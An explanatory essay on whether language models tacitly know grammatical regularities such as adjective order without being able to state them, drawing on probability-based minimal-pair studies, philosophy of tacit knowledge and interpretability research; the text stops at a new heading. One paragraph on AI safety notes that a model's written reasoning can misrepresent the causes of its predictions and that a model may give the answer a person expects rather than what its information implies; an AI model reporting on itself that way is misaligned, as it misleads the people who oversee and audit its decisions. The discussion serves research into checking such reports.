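# Do language models know tacit facts about human language that they never state, and how would one test it?

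## Language models, prediction and statements about language

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. To predict well, a model has to learn the regularities of the language in its training text, including many that speakers follow every day but cannot describe. Learning a regularity is different from being able to describe it. A model may give a wrong description, or none, for several possible reasons, which take some care to tell apart.

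### The order of adjectives

English speakers say "the big red ball" and hardly ever "the red big ball". Most of them could not say why. An article in The Conversation remarks that native speakers agree that "red big dog" sounds wrong, yet are mostly unaware of following a rule at all. The linguist Scontras (2026), in *Gregory Scontras*, a short talk about his research, makes the same point with "big brown box", and adds that speakers of Tagalog, a language unrelated to English, have the same preferences. In Arabic and Vietnamese, where adjectives can follow the noun, the order is the mirror image: colour stays next to the noun and size stands further away. A speaker who gets all this right and can explain none of it has tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that guides what someone does with language and that they do not, or cannot, put into words. (Philosophers disagree about what more it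 takes to know a rule in this way.)

The rule for adjective order is publicly known, though. New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) broadcast a popular version by the writer Mark Forsyth: opinion, size, age, shape, colour, origin, material, purpose. Quartz reproduced a page from a Cambridge University Press grammar for foreign learners that sets out the order in the same way, and reported that students in Hungary memorise it. Many people who learned English at school therefore know explicitly an order that most native speakers know only tacitly.

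Linguists have looked for a more general principle behind the list. For *Subjectivity Predicts Adjective Ordering Preferences* (2017), Scontras, Degen and Goodman showed 45 native speakers pairs such as "the red small chair" and "the small red chair" and asked them to mark on a slider which sounded more natural. A second group rated how subjective each adjective was. "Big" is more subjective than "brown" because two people can more easily disagree about whether a box is big without either being wrong. Speakers tended to prefer the more subjective adjective further from the noun, and subjectivity accounted for 85% of the variation in ordering preferences for 26 common adjectives. With a wider set of adjectives the figure fell to 51%, or 61% without superlatives such as "biggest".

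*Evaluating a Century of Progress on the Cognitive Science of Adjective Ordering* (Dyer, Torres and colleagues, 2023) then combined subjectivity with other factors from the literature, such as word length and how strongly an adjective and a noun go together. The combination predicted 71% of the orders in real text, both in English alone and across languages that put both adjectives before the noun, compared with about 50% for guessing. A neural network that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers summarising the contexts in which each word appears, reached 88%. Speakers therefore follow something that linguists' statements only partly capture.

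### Predicting the next token

A language model is first trained to predict text, in a phase called pre-training. The training program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the model the beginning of a document. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. It repeats this across an enormous quantity of text.

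*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs some form of the procedure for multiplying. Continuing a text correctly can also require grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", which might be followed by "is" or "are". The verb has to agree with the plural "keys" rather than the nearer singular noun, "cabinet", so a model that gives "are" the higher probability is following English agreement. The training procedure only raises the probability of "are" in places where a writer wrote "are", and doesn't include a rule that verbs agree with their subjects.

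These predictions also yield a probability for a whole sentence: multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on. The product quickly becomes tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn it into a sum:

log P(sentence) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + log P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) + …

The result is a negative number, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the sentence. Researchers can compute it from the model's output without asking the model any questions, and it directly measures what the model has learned.

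### Comparing two sentences

A sentence's probability alone is a poor guide to whether the sentence is grammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", although both are grammatical, because people write the first more often. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, even gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", probably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

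A sentence's probability is tiny and not very informative by itself, so researchers usually compare minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one feature that makes one acceptable and the other not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives "She kicked the big red ball" a natural log probability of −38.2 and "She kicked the red big ball" one of −41.0. The difference is 2.8, and e^2.8 is about 16, so the model gives the first sentence about 16 times the probability of the second. Because the two sentences contain the same words, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of their order.

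Hu and colleagues give this practice a formal justification. They treat every sentence in a body of text as the product of two hidden things, the message m that someone wanted to convey and whether that person put it into words correctly (G = 1) or with an error (G = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, G) · P(G | m) · P(m), summed over all messages and both values of G.

If errors have a small probability ε and a writer can make one in K ways, a correct sentence has a probability of about P(m)(1 − ε), and a version with one error has a probability of about P(m) · ε(1 − ε)/K. These estimates ignore the small contributions of other messages. The ratio of the first to the second is K/ε. The comparison is meant to cancel the probability of the message, P(m), but in practice the cancellation is only approximate because two sentences rarely match perfectly in meaning.

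Adjective order is less strict than agreement. "The red big ball" is odd rather than impossible, and context can reverse the preference, as when someone asks for the *wooden* large box and not the plastic one. Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024) therefore measured degrees of preference in *Black Big Boxes*. They took 9,396 sentences in which two adjectives modify a noun, swapped the adjectives, and computed the difference in log probability between the two versions. They counted a model as right when it favoured the original order. Within Pythia, a family of open models, accuracy rose from 85.0% for the smallest model to 91.7% for the largest. Four other open models, among them Llama 3 and Qwen 3, scored between 89% and 91%. Subjectivity alone predicted 69.3% of these orders.

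Much of this performance reflects frequency. Choosing whichever order of the two adjectives is more common in Pythia's training text gives the right answer 86.8% of the time. But stored phrases don't explain all of it, because early in training, Pythia models chose the right order for up to about 85% of adjective pairs that had not yet appeared in training in either order.

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, tested a related regularity under stricter conditions. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". Before training, they rewrote every phrase that combined demonstratives ("these"), numerals or adjectives, so that no noun kept more than one of these modifiers. Small models of three sizes, trained only on this text, still favoured the human order in 70% to 76% of test pairs. The models' preference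 was strongest for a demonstrative with a numeral, whereas people's is typically strongest for a demonstrative with an adjective. The experiment did not test two adjectives together, as in "big red ball", but it makes it plausible that a model can acquire an ordering preference without seeing an example of the order.

### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is a model that has only been through pre-training. It continues documents, so when given a question it may supply an answer or produce five more questions, as if the text came from a worksheet. Marks and colleagues describe the next phase, post-training, in which developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its parameters so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want. The familiar chatbots run on post-trained models. Fine-tuning is the broader term for any further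 training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

A base model's probabilities reflect only text prediction, so they are a cleaner measure than a fine-tuned model's, but a base model is harder to question. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, observes that a base model's probabilities track grammaticality, yet the same model appears unable to judge a sentence when asked. In his preliminary tests, the ability to separate grammar from meaning explicitly seemed to emerge after fine-tuning on a small set of examples, none of which contained a grammaticality judgement. If that result holds up, the fine-tuning probably taught the model little grammar and instead changed what it could do with the grammar it already had.

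Post-trained models readily answer questions, but their owners do not always let outsiders see the models' token probabilities. Hu and Levy reported in 2023 that OpenAI had just withdrawn access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models, so researchers had little to study except its answers.

Researchers who have a model's parameters can also study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the sentence from these numbers, such as whether the subject is plural. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) cites both kinds of experiment as evidence that language models represent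 the hierarchical structure of sentences.

### Following, judging and stating

A model might do three things with a regularity such as the order of adjectives. It can follow the regularity by giving "the big red ball" a higher probability than "the red big ball". It can answer correctly when someone asks whether a particular sentence, such as "She kicked the red big ball", is good English (an asked judgement). Or it can state the regularity in general terms, for instance that size comes before colour (a stated rule).

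A model may follow the rules of grammar without being able to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues note that a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" would have the same knowledge of linguistic structure but be unable to answer a question that used the word. Even a question that avoids such terms may not reveal what the model knows. Hu and Levy compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet" with their probabilities after a prompt that quotes the fragment and asks what word is most likely to come next. The two sets of probabilities should be identical, but they may not be. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that a model might answer questions about language using an entirely different system from the one it uses to produce language.

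Being able to judge whether a phrase is acceptable also doesn't guarantee being able to state the rule. Some adults reject "red big dog" but cannot say why. Lupyan's five-year-old child speaks competently but cannot say what makes a sentence ungrammatical.

A model may also state a correct rule that its predictions don't depend on. Forsyth's list and the textbook version are in print, so a model may well have been trained on them. If it lists "opinion, size, age, shape" on request, it may be repeating a grammar book, while its predictions come from millions of ordinary phrases in its training data. The rule would be roughly true of English, but it would be unclear whether it describes how the model orders adjectives. Adjective order is therefore a convenient example, but it is hard to use as a test. Jumelet and colleagues did not ask their models to state the order, so their results show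 only whether the models follow it.

The question concerns the gap between following a regularity and stating it. Judging examples falls somewhere between the two, and it is worth measuring too, partly because judgments are easier to score than general descriptions.

That gap matters for AI safety because asking a model is the easiest way to find out what it relies on. Suppose a model screens job applications, and its decisions depend on some feature of the wording that it picked up in training. If people cannot get the model to identify that feature, they cannot check whether it is fair to use. A fluent answer may not help. Hu and Levy cite a finding by Turpin and colleagues that the reasoning a model writes out can systematically misrepresent the causes of its prediction. In a document meant to shape the character of its Claude models, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be less certain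 than humans are about whether its introspective reports match what happens inside it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also argued that a model may learn to give the answer a person would give, regardless of what its own information implies. Nobody has an independent record of what the model relies on when it screens applications, but researchers studying grammar can at least compare a stated rule with the model's own probabilities on thousands of minimal pairs and count how often the two agree.

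## What it means to know a rule without stating it

A stated rule could match a model's predictions on every minimal pair without being the rule the model uses. The model could make the same predictions by using a different rule or by storing many separate cases. Philosophers and linguists faced this problem long before language models existed, when they asked what people know when they speak well but cannot explain how.

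### Skills and unconscious grammar

Michael Polanyi observes in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still be able to ride. He later made the general point in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist's false explanation is no evidence that he cannot ride, and by the same reasoning, a language model that explains adjective order badly may still have learned it well.

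Polanyi explains tacit knowledge in terms of attention. Someone who recognises a face attends to the face and relies on its details without attending to them, so he can report them only vaguely. The British police gave witnesses a file of 550 facial features to assemble a likeness from, and even then the picture served only as one clue among others. This explanation concerns human awareness, and it is unclear what would correspond to that in a language model. Polanyi's remark about studies of movement carries over more easily. Researchers can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill such as cycling, but cyclists could perform those acts before anyone identified them. Knowledge can therefore be tacit for the person who has it even when someone else can state it.

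The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing that certain statements are true. Suppose every intelligent act required a person to consult a rule first. Because people can consult a rule well or badly, consulting it would require another rule, and so on without end. On Ryle's view, a speaker who orders adjectives correctly has an ability, and that ability need not depend on an unstated rule inside the speaker.

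Noam Chomsky took nearly the opposite view of language. He argued that speakers can understand sentences they have never met because each has internalised a grammar, a system of rules. In 1965 he held that speakers need not be aware of these rules, may be unable to become aware of them, and may describe them wrongly. If Ryle is right, a speaker asked for the rule behind adjective order may have no rule to report, whereas Chomsky's view implies that the rule exists but the speaker cannot get at it.

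Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, tried to explain what "cannot get at it" means. He describes a person without grammatical training who has learned from examples to label sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". The person calls a new sentence grammatical, and presumably believes that it is, but cannot say what led to this belief. Stich calls the states that produced it subdoxastic, meaning that they help cause beliefs but are not beliefs. People cannot consciously access or report these states, which are also largely isolated from inference. Suppose a speaker's language system stores some rule *r*, and the speaker comes to believe that if *r* holds, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A speaker who also believed *r* would probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but one who only stores *r* will not.

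A researcher could try the same test on a model by telling it that if English has rule *r*, then *p* is true, and seeing whether it concludes *p*. The rule would have to be unpublished, because otherwise the model might have learned it from text about language, such as grammars, style guides and linguistics papers.

Stich also gives the example of an experiment by E. H. Hess, in which men compared two almost identical photographs of a young woman. They preferred the one in which Hess had enlarged the pupils, but could not say why. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked. Stich thinks the question would then have led them to form a new belief rather than revealed one they already held. Similarly, a researcher who asks a model a pointed enough question might create the knowledge they meant to uncover.

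### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, thought that Chomsky's unconscious rules needed a kind of evidence nobody had specified. In his terms, a rule fits behaviour when it describes the behaviour truly, and guides behaviour only when it is one of the causes. He imagined two systems of English grammar that allow exactly the same sentences, each taught at a different Danish school. The boys from both schools end up sounding alike. Both systems fit every boy's behaviour, but each guides only the boys who were taught it. Both also fit the behaviour of native speakers, but Quine said neither guides it, because he reserved guidance for people who know the rule and can state it. Chomsky's rules are supposed to do more than fit behaviour, by guiding speakers who can't state them.

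A small part of English shows the difficulty. Take ten size adjectives, ten colour adjectives and ten nouns, and consider two systems for combining them:

- The colour adjective, if there is one, joins the noun to make a unit, and the size adjective, if there is one, goes in front of that unit: big + (red ball).
- The adjectives join each other to make a unit, with size before colour, and that unit goes in front of the noun: (big red) + ball.

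Each adjective position holds one of ten words or stays empty, so each system allows 11 × 11 × 10 = 1,210 phrases, and the two sets are identical. Both include "big red ball", "big ball", "red ball" and "ball", and both exclude "red big ball". A speaker who accepts all 1,210 phrases and rejects every other string fits both systems, so collecting more judgements cannot distinguish between them.

No phrase covered by the two systems above can distinguish them, so the problem is worse than an ordinary shortage of data. The rules "size before colour" and "the more subjective adjective first" also give the same order for "big red ball", and for every other pairing of a size with a colour if people rate all the size words as more subjective than the colour words. But only the subjectivity rule gives an order for two size adjectives, so a researcher can test it there.

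Asking speakers doesn't settle the matter either. Quine considers asking them whether the real parts of a phrase *ABC* are *AB* and *C* or *A* and *BC*, and objects that the linguist doesn't yet know what would make either answer correct. He allows that other behaviour might help, such as which transformations or inferences speakers accept. English speakers can say "Ann has the big red ball and Bob has the small one" and mean that Bob's ball is red too, which suggests that "red ball" is a unit that "one" can replace. But someone who groups the phrase as "big red" and "ball" could add a special rule for "one", and the two systems would again agree on every sentence. Most linguists would prefer the system without the special rule because it is simpler, but they would need a further argument to show that it is the one in the speaker's head.

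Quine quotes Chomsky's remark that the probability of a sentence is a useless notion, since his chance of uttering any particular English sentence is indistinguishable from his chance of uttering a Japanese one. Quine replies that dispositions only make sense in specified circumstances, just as being soluble means dissolving when put in water. The log probabilities used in minimal-pair tests meet this requirement, because researchers fix the preceding text and compare two continuations. These probabilities are far more precise than any measurement Quine could have made on a person, but they still only describe behaviour. Two models could give identical probabilities to every sentence and compute them differently.

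### One cause behind many judgements

The philosopher Gareth Evans agreed with Stich that a speaker's unconscious grammar is not a set of beliefs. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) reconstructs his reason. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous can avoid it, keep it from the family, or swallow small daily doses to build up resistance. A rat that the substance has made sick just avoids it. A speaker's grasp of what a word contributes to a sentence resembles the rat's state, because the speaker can use it only to understand sentences that contain the word. Evans therefore treated tacit knowledge as a disposition, but required that some underlying state cause the behaviour.

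Evans's example is a language with ten names and ten predicates, such as "is bald", which combine to form 100 sentences. One theory of this language has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21, one for each word and one for combining a name with a predicate. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so both fit what a speaker understands. Evans claims that they differ about what is inside the speaker. If the first theory is right, the speaker has 100 separate states, one for each sentence. If the second is right, the speaker has 20, one for each word, and uses two of them to understand any sentence. Each of these 20 states is involved in understanding ten sentences.

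Evans named two findings that would favour the shorter theory. One is that people who have met words in some sentences can understand new combinations of those words without further teaching. The other is that people who stop understanding one sentence, through illness or forgetting, tend to stop understanding others that share a word with it.

Wright accepts that such findings would be significant, but he doubts that they favour one theory of meaning over another. A scientist could keep the list of a hundred sentences and add that a single brain state is involved in every sentence containing a given name. This would describe the causes without crediting the speaker with knowledge of any axiom. Wright also points out that Evans has twenty states for 21 axioms, with none for the axiom that combines names with predicates. This gap matters for grammar, which consists largely of rules of combination.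 One state per word would not capture a rule such as "size before colour".

Martin Davies gave a more general version, which Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out and applies to language models. Davies considers any pattern in a system's inputs and outputs, and asks whether a single component of the system is at work in all the cases that show the pattern. If there is one, the process is causally systematic relative to that pattern. This is his main condition for tacit knowledge. He adds that the inputs and outputs must represent something, which he calls semantic description. He also requires syntactic structure, by which he means that inputs of the same kind share a physical property that brings the common component into play. (The word "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.)

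If a common component produces a whole family of outputs, altering it should change the whole family and leave other outputs alone. If the network has instead memorised each case separately, altering one stored case should change only that case. To test this for adjective order, a researcher would look for a component whose alteration weakens the model's preference for "big red ball" over "red big ball" and "small blue car" over "blue small car", and also weakens its preference for the usual order in adjective pairs that rarely or never occurred in training. The same alteration should not affect the model's preference for "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

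An experiment of this kind supplies some of the content that Quine found missing from Chomsky's middle ground. It might even let us decide between the two groupings of "big red ball", if the model builds and reuses a representation of "red ball" as a unit. It cannot distinguish rules that make the same predictions about both causes and sentences, but it is hard to see how such rules would differ.

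### Whether neural networks can meet the conditions

Davies himself denied in 1990 that the usual kind of neural network could have tacit knowledge. Such a network represents each input as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" is likely to differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If the inputs that contain "coffee" have no property in common, nothing ensures that they all engage the same component. In that case the network doesn't meet the condition of syntactic structure, so it lacks the causal systematicity that tacit knowledge requires.

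*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) discusses a related view from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. On this view, a theory of grammar describes an idealised part of what a network does, much as Newton's laws approximate a more accurate physics, but the network's behaviour does not come from knowing the theory, even tacitly. This could be true of adjective order, since a neural network predicts the order better than the principles linguists have stated. Those principles may only be a rough description of whatever produces the order.

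Budding argues that Davies's objection does not apply to current language models. She first takes the condition of semantic description to be met, because the models' inputs and outputs are words, which refer to things by convention. This step depends on neither experiments nor architecture. Davies stated the condition loosely enough to allow Budding's reading, though a critic might say that the words have meaning only for the people who read them.

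She then weakens the condition of syntactic structure. She argues that inputs with similar meanings need not share an identical property, as long as the model maps them to nearby regions of a vector space, from which they can reach the same later processing. She supports this mainly by pointing to the architecture of language models. Their embedding layer turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers), and training gives similar words similar vectors. Budding cites experiments that found colour similarity and word meaning reflected in these vectors, but concedes that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs then follow identical paths.

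The architecture supports most of this step, but not all of it. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the embedding layer gives a token the same vector in every context, apart from any information about its position, and later layers incorporate the context. The network therefore receives the same vector for "coffee" each time. But the embedding layer does not group two sentences that express the same fact in different words. Any such grouping happens in the later layers as a result of training, so only experiments can establish it.

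Budding does rely on experiments for causal systematicity, and discusses the results that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 on GPT-J, an early open model. The researchers first disrupted the model's activations so that it failed to complete sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", then restored activations until the right answer came back. This pointed to certain layers in the middle of the network. Next they altered the weights of one such layer to install a false fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. The edited model also gave answers consistent with the new location when the prompt was worded differently, and even described people passing the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower. Most unrelated facts stayed the same, but the edits sometimes failed to carry over to a paraphrase and sometimes affected other facts.

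Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. She reports that Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023 and found that editing other places in the network worked about as well as editing the places the tracing had picked out. This is a serious difficulty for the argument, because a successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but Davies's condition requires that the layer was producing the answer before anyone edited it. Budding also notes that a fact may be spread over several layers, and that the same units often take part in several unrelated processes.

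The experiments also concern the locations of monuments rather than grammar, which Budding leaves aside because she regards the evidence that models represent grammatical rules as already fairly robust. More importantly, her argument, if it succeeds, shows that something inside a model can play the part of a rule, but it leaves open whether the model can put that rule into words. Davies and Budding call knowledge tacit when a rule shapes a system's behaviour without being written out anywhere for an observer to read, as it would be in a conventional program. A system might have such knowledge and still be able to state it. For example, a model that has learned where the Eiffel Tower is will say so when asked.

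### Unsaid and hard to say

The sociologist Harry Collins, in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorts tacit knowledge by what makes it tacit. People could put relational tacit knowledge into words but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or don't realise that the listener lacks it. Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Physicists can write down how a bicycle stays upright, but a rider cannot work through the equations fast enough to use them to balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as when a cyclist in traffic knows what other road users will expect. Collins thinks that people acquire it only by taking part in the society, and that nobody knows how to write it all down. He counts fluency in a language as collective tacit knowledge.

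Adjective order looks largely relational in Collins's scheme, since grammarians have already put it into words. A model that has never stated the order may not have been asked. A model could also be like the cyclist, if its predictions depended on so many small influences that no statement of usable length would capture them. Collective knowledge is harder to place, because a language model takes little part in the life of a society but has been trained on an enormous amount of its members' writing. Collins's distinctions are useful mainly as a caution that a model's failure to state a rule doesn't show which of these cases applies. Finding out whether a regularity has a short statement at all requires measurement.

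### A working definition

A usable definition needs both Polanyi's requirement about telling and Davies's requirement about causes. A model has tacit knowledge of a regularity when the regularity guides what the model does with language, and the model does not, or cannot, put it into words. "Guides" has Davies's sense, not Quine's, so a common internal cause must be at work across the cases the regularity covers, including cases the model has not met before. This is a matter of degree, since one component may account for most of the cases but not the rest. "Knowledge" has the weak sense that Evans and Stich would accept, which does not imply that the model believes the rule. The definition includes both "does not" and "cannot" because a model that fails to state a rule in answer to one question may state it in answer to another.

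Most studies of grammar in language models measure probabilities without altering anything inside the model. They can still provide evidence of guidance, the kind of evidence Evans expected from people learning new combinations. For example, the Pythia models succeeded with adjective pairs they had not yet seen, which makes a common cause likely but does not identify it.

A lookup table is a hard case for the definition. Suppose a program stores the right answer for each of the hundred pairings of ten size adjectives with ten colour adjectives. Its answers all fit "size before colour", but deleting the entry for "big" and "red" leaves the other 99 unchanged, and the program has no answer for "turquoise" if that colour was not on the list. It stores a hundred separate facts without knowing the rule. A table could not cover a whole language, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80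 strings of twenty words, roughly the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. A real model could still work partly like a table, with stored answers for common phrases and something more general for rare ones, and researchers who test only common phrases would not notice the difference.

A model might recite the English adjective order "opinion, size, age, shape, colour" on request, yet give "the red big ball" a higher probability than "the big red ball". It has learned the list from text about language, but it has no tacit knowledge of the order, because the order does not guide its predictions. A model that recites the list and also orders adjectives correctly is harder to classify, because the recitation may have nothing to do with the predictions. An experimenter could check by altering whatever produces the ordering. If the model then gave "the red big ball" the higher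 probability but still recited the same list, its knowledge of the order before the change was tacit.

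## The argument that models learn what people rarely write down

A definition of tacit knowledge leaves open whether language models have any. The main reason for expecting that they do is an argument from how they learn:

1. Text displays many regularities of language that it seldom describes.
2. To predict text well, a model has to capture these regularities.
3. A model learns to describe language mainly from text about language.
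4. So a model will hold regularities that it has never learned to describe.

The argument does not fully support its conclusion. Its premise is only that such descriptions are rare, and models learn from trillions of words, so a description that very few people have read may still appear in the training text hundreds of times. A model might also be able to work out a description of a regularity that its training text never describes.

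### What people leave unsaid

The best evidence for the first premise comes from research on reporting bias, the mismatch between how common things are and how often people write about them. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme drew attention to it in 2013. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives two examples. Writers may seldom mention that grass is green because they assume readers know it. News text mentions plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common.

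*The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which says that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The same principle affects photo captions. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a person captioning a photo of a cat to the left of a dog may well write "a cat and a dog", because "left of" would give one of the animals undue importance.

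The bias makes text a poor guide to obvious facts. For *The World of an Octopus*, researchers asked people about the typical colours of objects and compared their answers with the colours mentioned in text. On most measures, text matched people's answers better for objects that come in several colours than for objects that have only one. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes a similar problem. People write at length about unusual events and take ordinary ones for granted, which makes it harder for models to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Impossible events hardly appear in text at all, and models correctly give them low probabilities. Blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals seem to reflect the same gaps in what sighted people say.

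More training can make up for some of this. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked PaLM and GPT-3, two very large models of the time, for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that models of this size can overcome some kinds of reporting bias, even though they learn from text alone.

These studies concern facts about the world. Facts about language suit the argument better because text can show them even when nobody states them. If nobody writes that bananas are yellow, the colour is missing from the text, but phrases like "big red ball" still show that size comes before colour when nobody writes down the rule. Grice's maxim also suggests why people would leave the rule unstated, since native speakers have no need to tell each other about it. But none of these studies counted how often text describes language, so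 the claim that people rarely state such rules rests on an analogy with facts about the world.

### What linguists have written down

Grammar books for foreign learners do explain what native speakers take for granted, and linguists describe it professionally. Futrell and Mahowald list some of the topics that they and their colleagues have studied in language models, including case marking, the choice between "gave Mary the book" and "gave the book to Mary", and garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation. They say that none of this research would have been possible without linguistics. So the regularities that researchers can test most easily in models are usually ones that linguists have already described.

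Candidates for tacit knowledge therefore fall into three groups:

- documented rules, which specialists or teachers have written down, such as adjective order and subject-verb agreement;
- undocumented rules, which nobody has written down but someone could state in a sentence or two, such as a habit of punctuation among the members of a small online forum;
- patterns with no known description, such as whatever allowed Dyer and colleagues' neural network to predict adjective order better than the linguists' factors did.

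The best test is to ask a model for an undocumented rule that a researcher has worked out independently. The model cannot have copied the rule, and the researcher can check its answer. Reciting a documented rule, such as adjective order, proves little because the model may have copied it. It also proves little if a model fails to describe a pattern that may be impossible to state briefly.

The first premise therefore holds for everyday text but not for all text. Nobody has counted the undocumented rules and undescribed patterns, so the number of regularities the premise covers is unknown.

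### Rules or fragments

A model might predict text well without learning a general rule. A lookup table giving the order of every pair of 1,000 adjectives would need 499,500 entries, whereas a rule such as "the more subjective adjective comes first" is much more compact and also covers new pairs.

The model could instead store one number for each adjective, representing how far from the noun it tends to stand, and put the adjective with the higher number first. With only 1,000 numbers it could order every pair, including adjectives it had never seen together, yet nothing inside it would correspond to the rule "size before colour". To state that rule, it would have to detect that size adjectives tend to have higher numbers than colour adjectives, which it never needs to do to predict text. The Pythia models' success with unseen pairs shows that they do more than store pairs, but they could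 be using such a list of numbers.

Linguists have argued about a broader version of this question. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, defends the linguist Witold Mańczak's view that rules are simply high-frequency patterns and exceptions are low-frequency ones. On this view, grammar is a description that linguists extract from texts afterwards. Borchmann thinks language models generalise by analogy. Early models that only counted word sequences treated "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs" as unrelated. Current models give similar words similar vectors, so what they learn from one sentence carries over to the other.

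Other linguists agree that models learn statistical patterns but conclude from this that models miss what matters about language. Futrell and Mahowald quote Johan Bolhuis and colleagues, who call language models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic models of strings of words, whereas human language depends on a mental system that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system trained on strings can represent more than strings. People learn language from sound, but nobody infers that they can represent only patterns of sound.

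English questions show why the matter needs experiments. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the main clause's "is", the second one, to the front. Someone who had only met simple sentences such as "The dog is hungry" might instead conclude that the first "is" moves, and produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Both rules work for simple sentences, so getting those right does not show which rule a learner has acquired. Futrell and Mahowald report that in a 2018 study by Tom McCoy and colleagues, recurrent networks, an older design, learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on structure.

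This result counts against both a simple reading of the second premise and the claim that prediction can only produce shortcuts, because the same text can lead one network to a shortcut and another to the general rule. Futrell and Mahowald themselves accept that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and do not always generalise as people do.

The two sides may also disagree less about tacit knowledge than they appear to. If Budding is right about similar vectors, a model's analogies could have the common internal cause that Davies requires, whether or not we call it a rule.

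### Rules for invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow a rule when familiar patterns of text work against it. Critics call language models "stochastic parrots", and in its strong form the term implies that the models only recombine surface patterns. The researchers described the rules of invented languages in words and gave no examples of correct output. They tested GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024), OLMo (an open model), a base model from the Llama family, and Qwen with and without a phase of written reasoning. Each produced 50 outputs per rule.

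One set of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. The models wrote an ordinary story, then an ordinary story after a prompt that listed the rare pairs, then a story in a new language built from those pairs. In GPT-4o's median story for each task, the rare pairs made up 0%, 0.2% and 57% of all letter pairs. Listing the pairs therefore had much less effect on GPT-4o's stories than telling it to use them. But Llama's stories in the new language did not reliably differ from the ordinary stories it wrote after the prompt that listed the pairs.

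For another set, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb after each verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When also told to make the second verb unrelated in meaning to the first, every model chose less similar pairs. This goes against ordinary English, where neighbouring verbs tend to be related.

The hardest tasks involved translating between two invented languages. One task imposed about 15 constraints at once. For example, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so copying it would change the meaning. All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did. A second task had about 17 constraints and required answers made mostly of digits and punctuation, with no characters in common with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct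 answer and sometimes matched it exactly. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one of them, in unrelated contexts, so the models probably had not memorised the tasks. The results are hard to explain if models only reuse familiar sequences of words. But the steep drop on the last task suggests that these models still depended heavily on familiar forms. (GPT-4o is two years old, so its low score is no guide to what current models can do.)

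Zimmerman and colleagues also gave the models a rule in words and looked for it in their output, whereas a model learning English sees text that follows the rule and must learn the pattern without being told it. Their study makes it more plausible that models can represent general rules, but it doesn't show that they do so for adjective order. The second premise is therefore safest in a weaker form: to predict text well, a model needs something that extends to new cases, but this need not resemble the rule a linguist would write.

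### Learning to describe things in general

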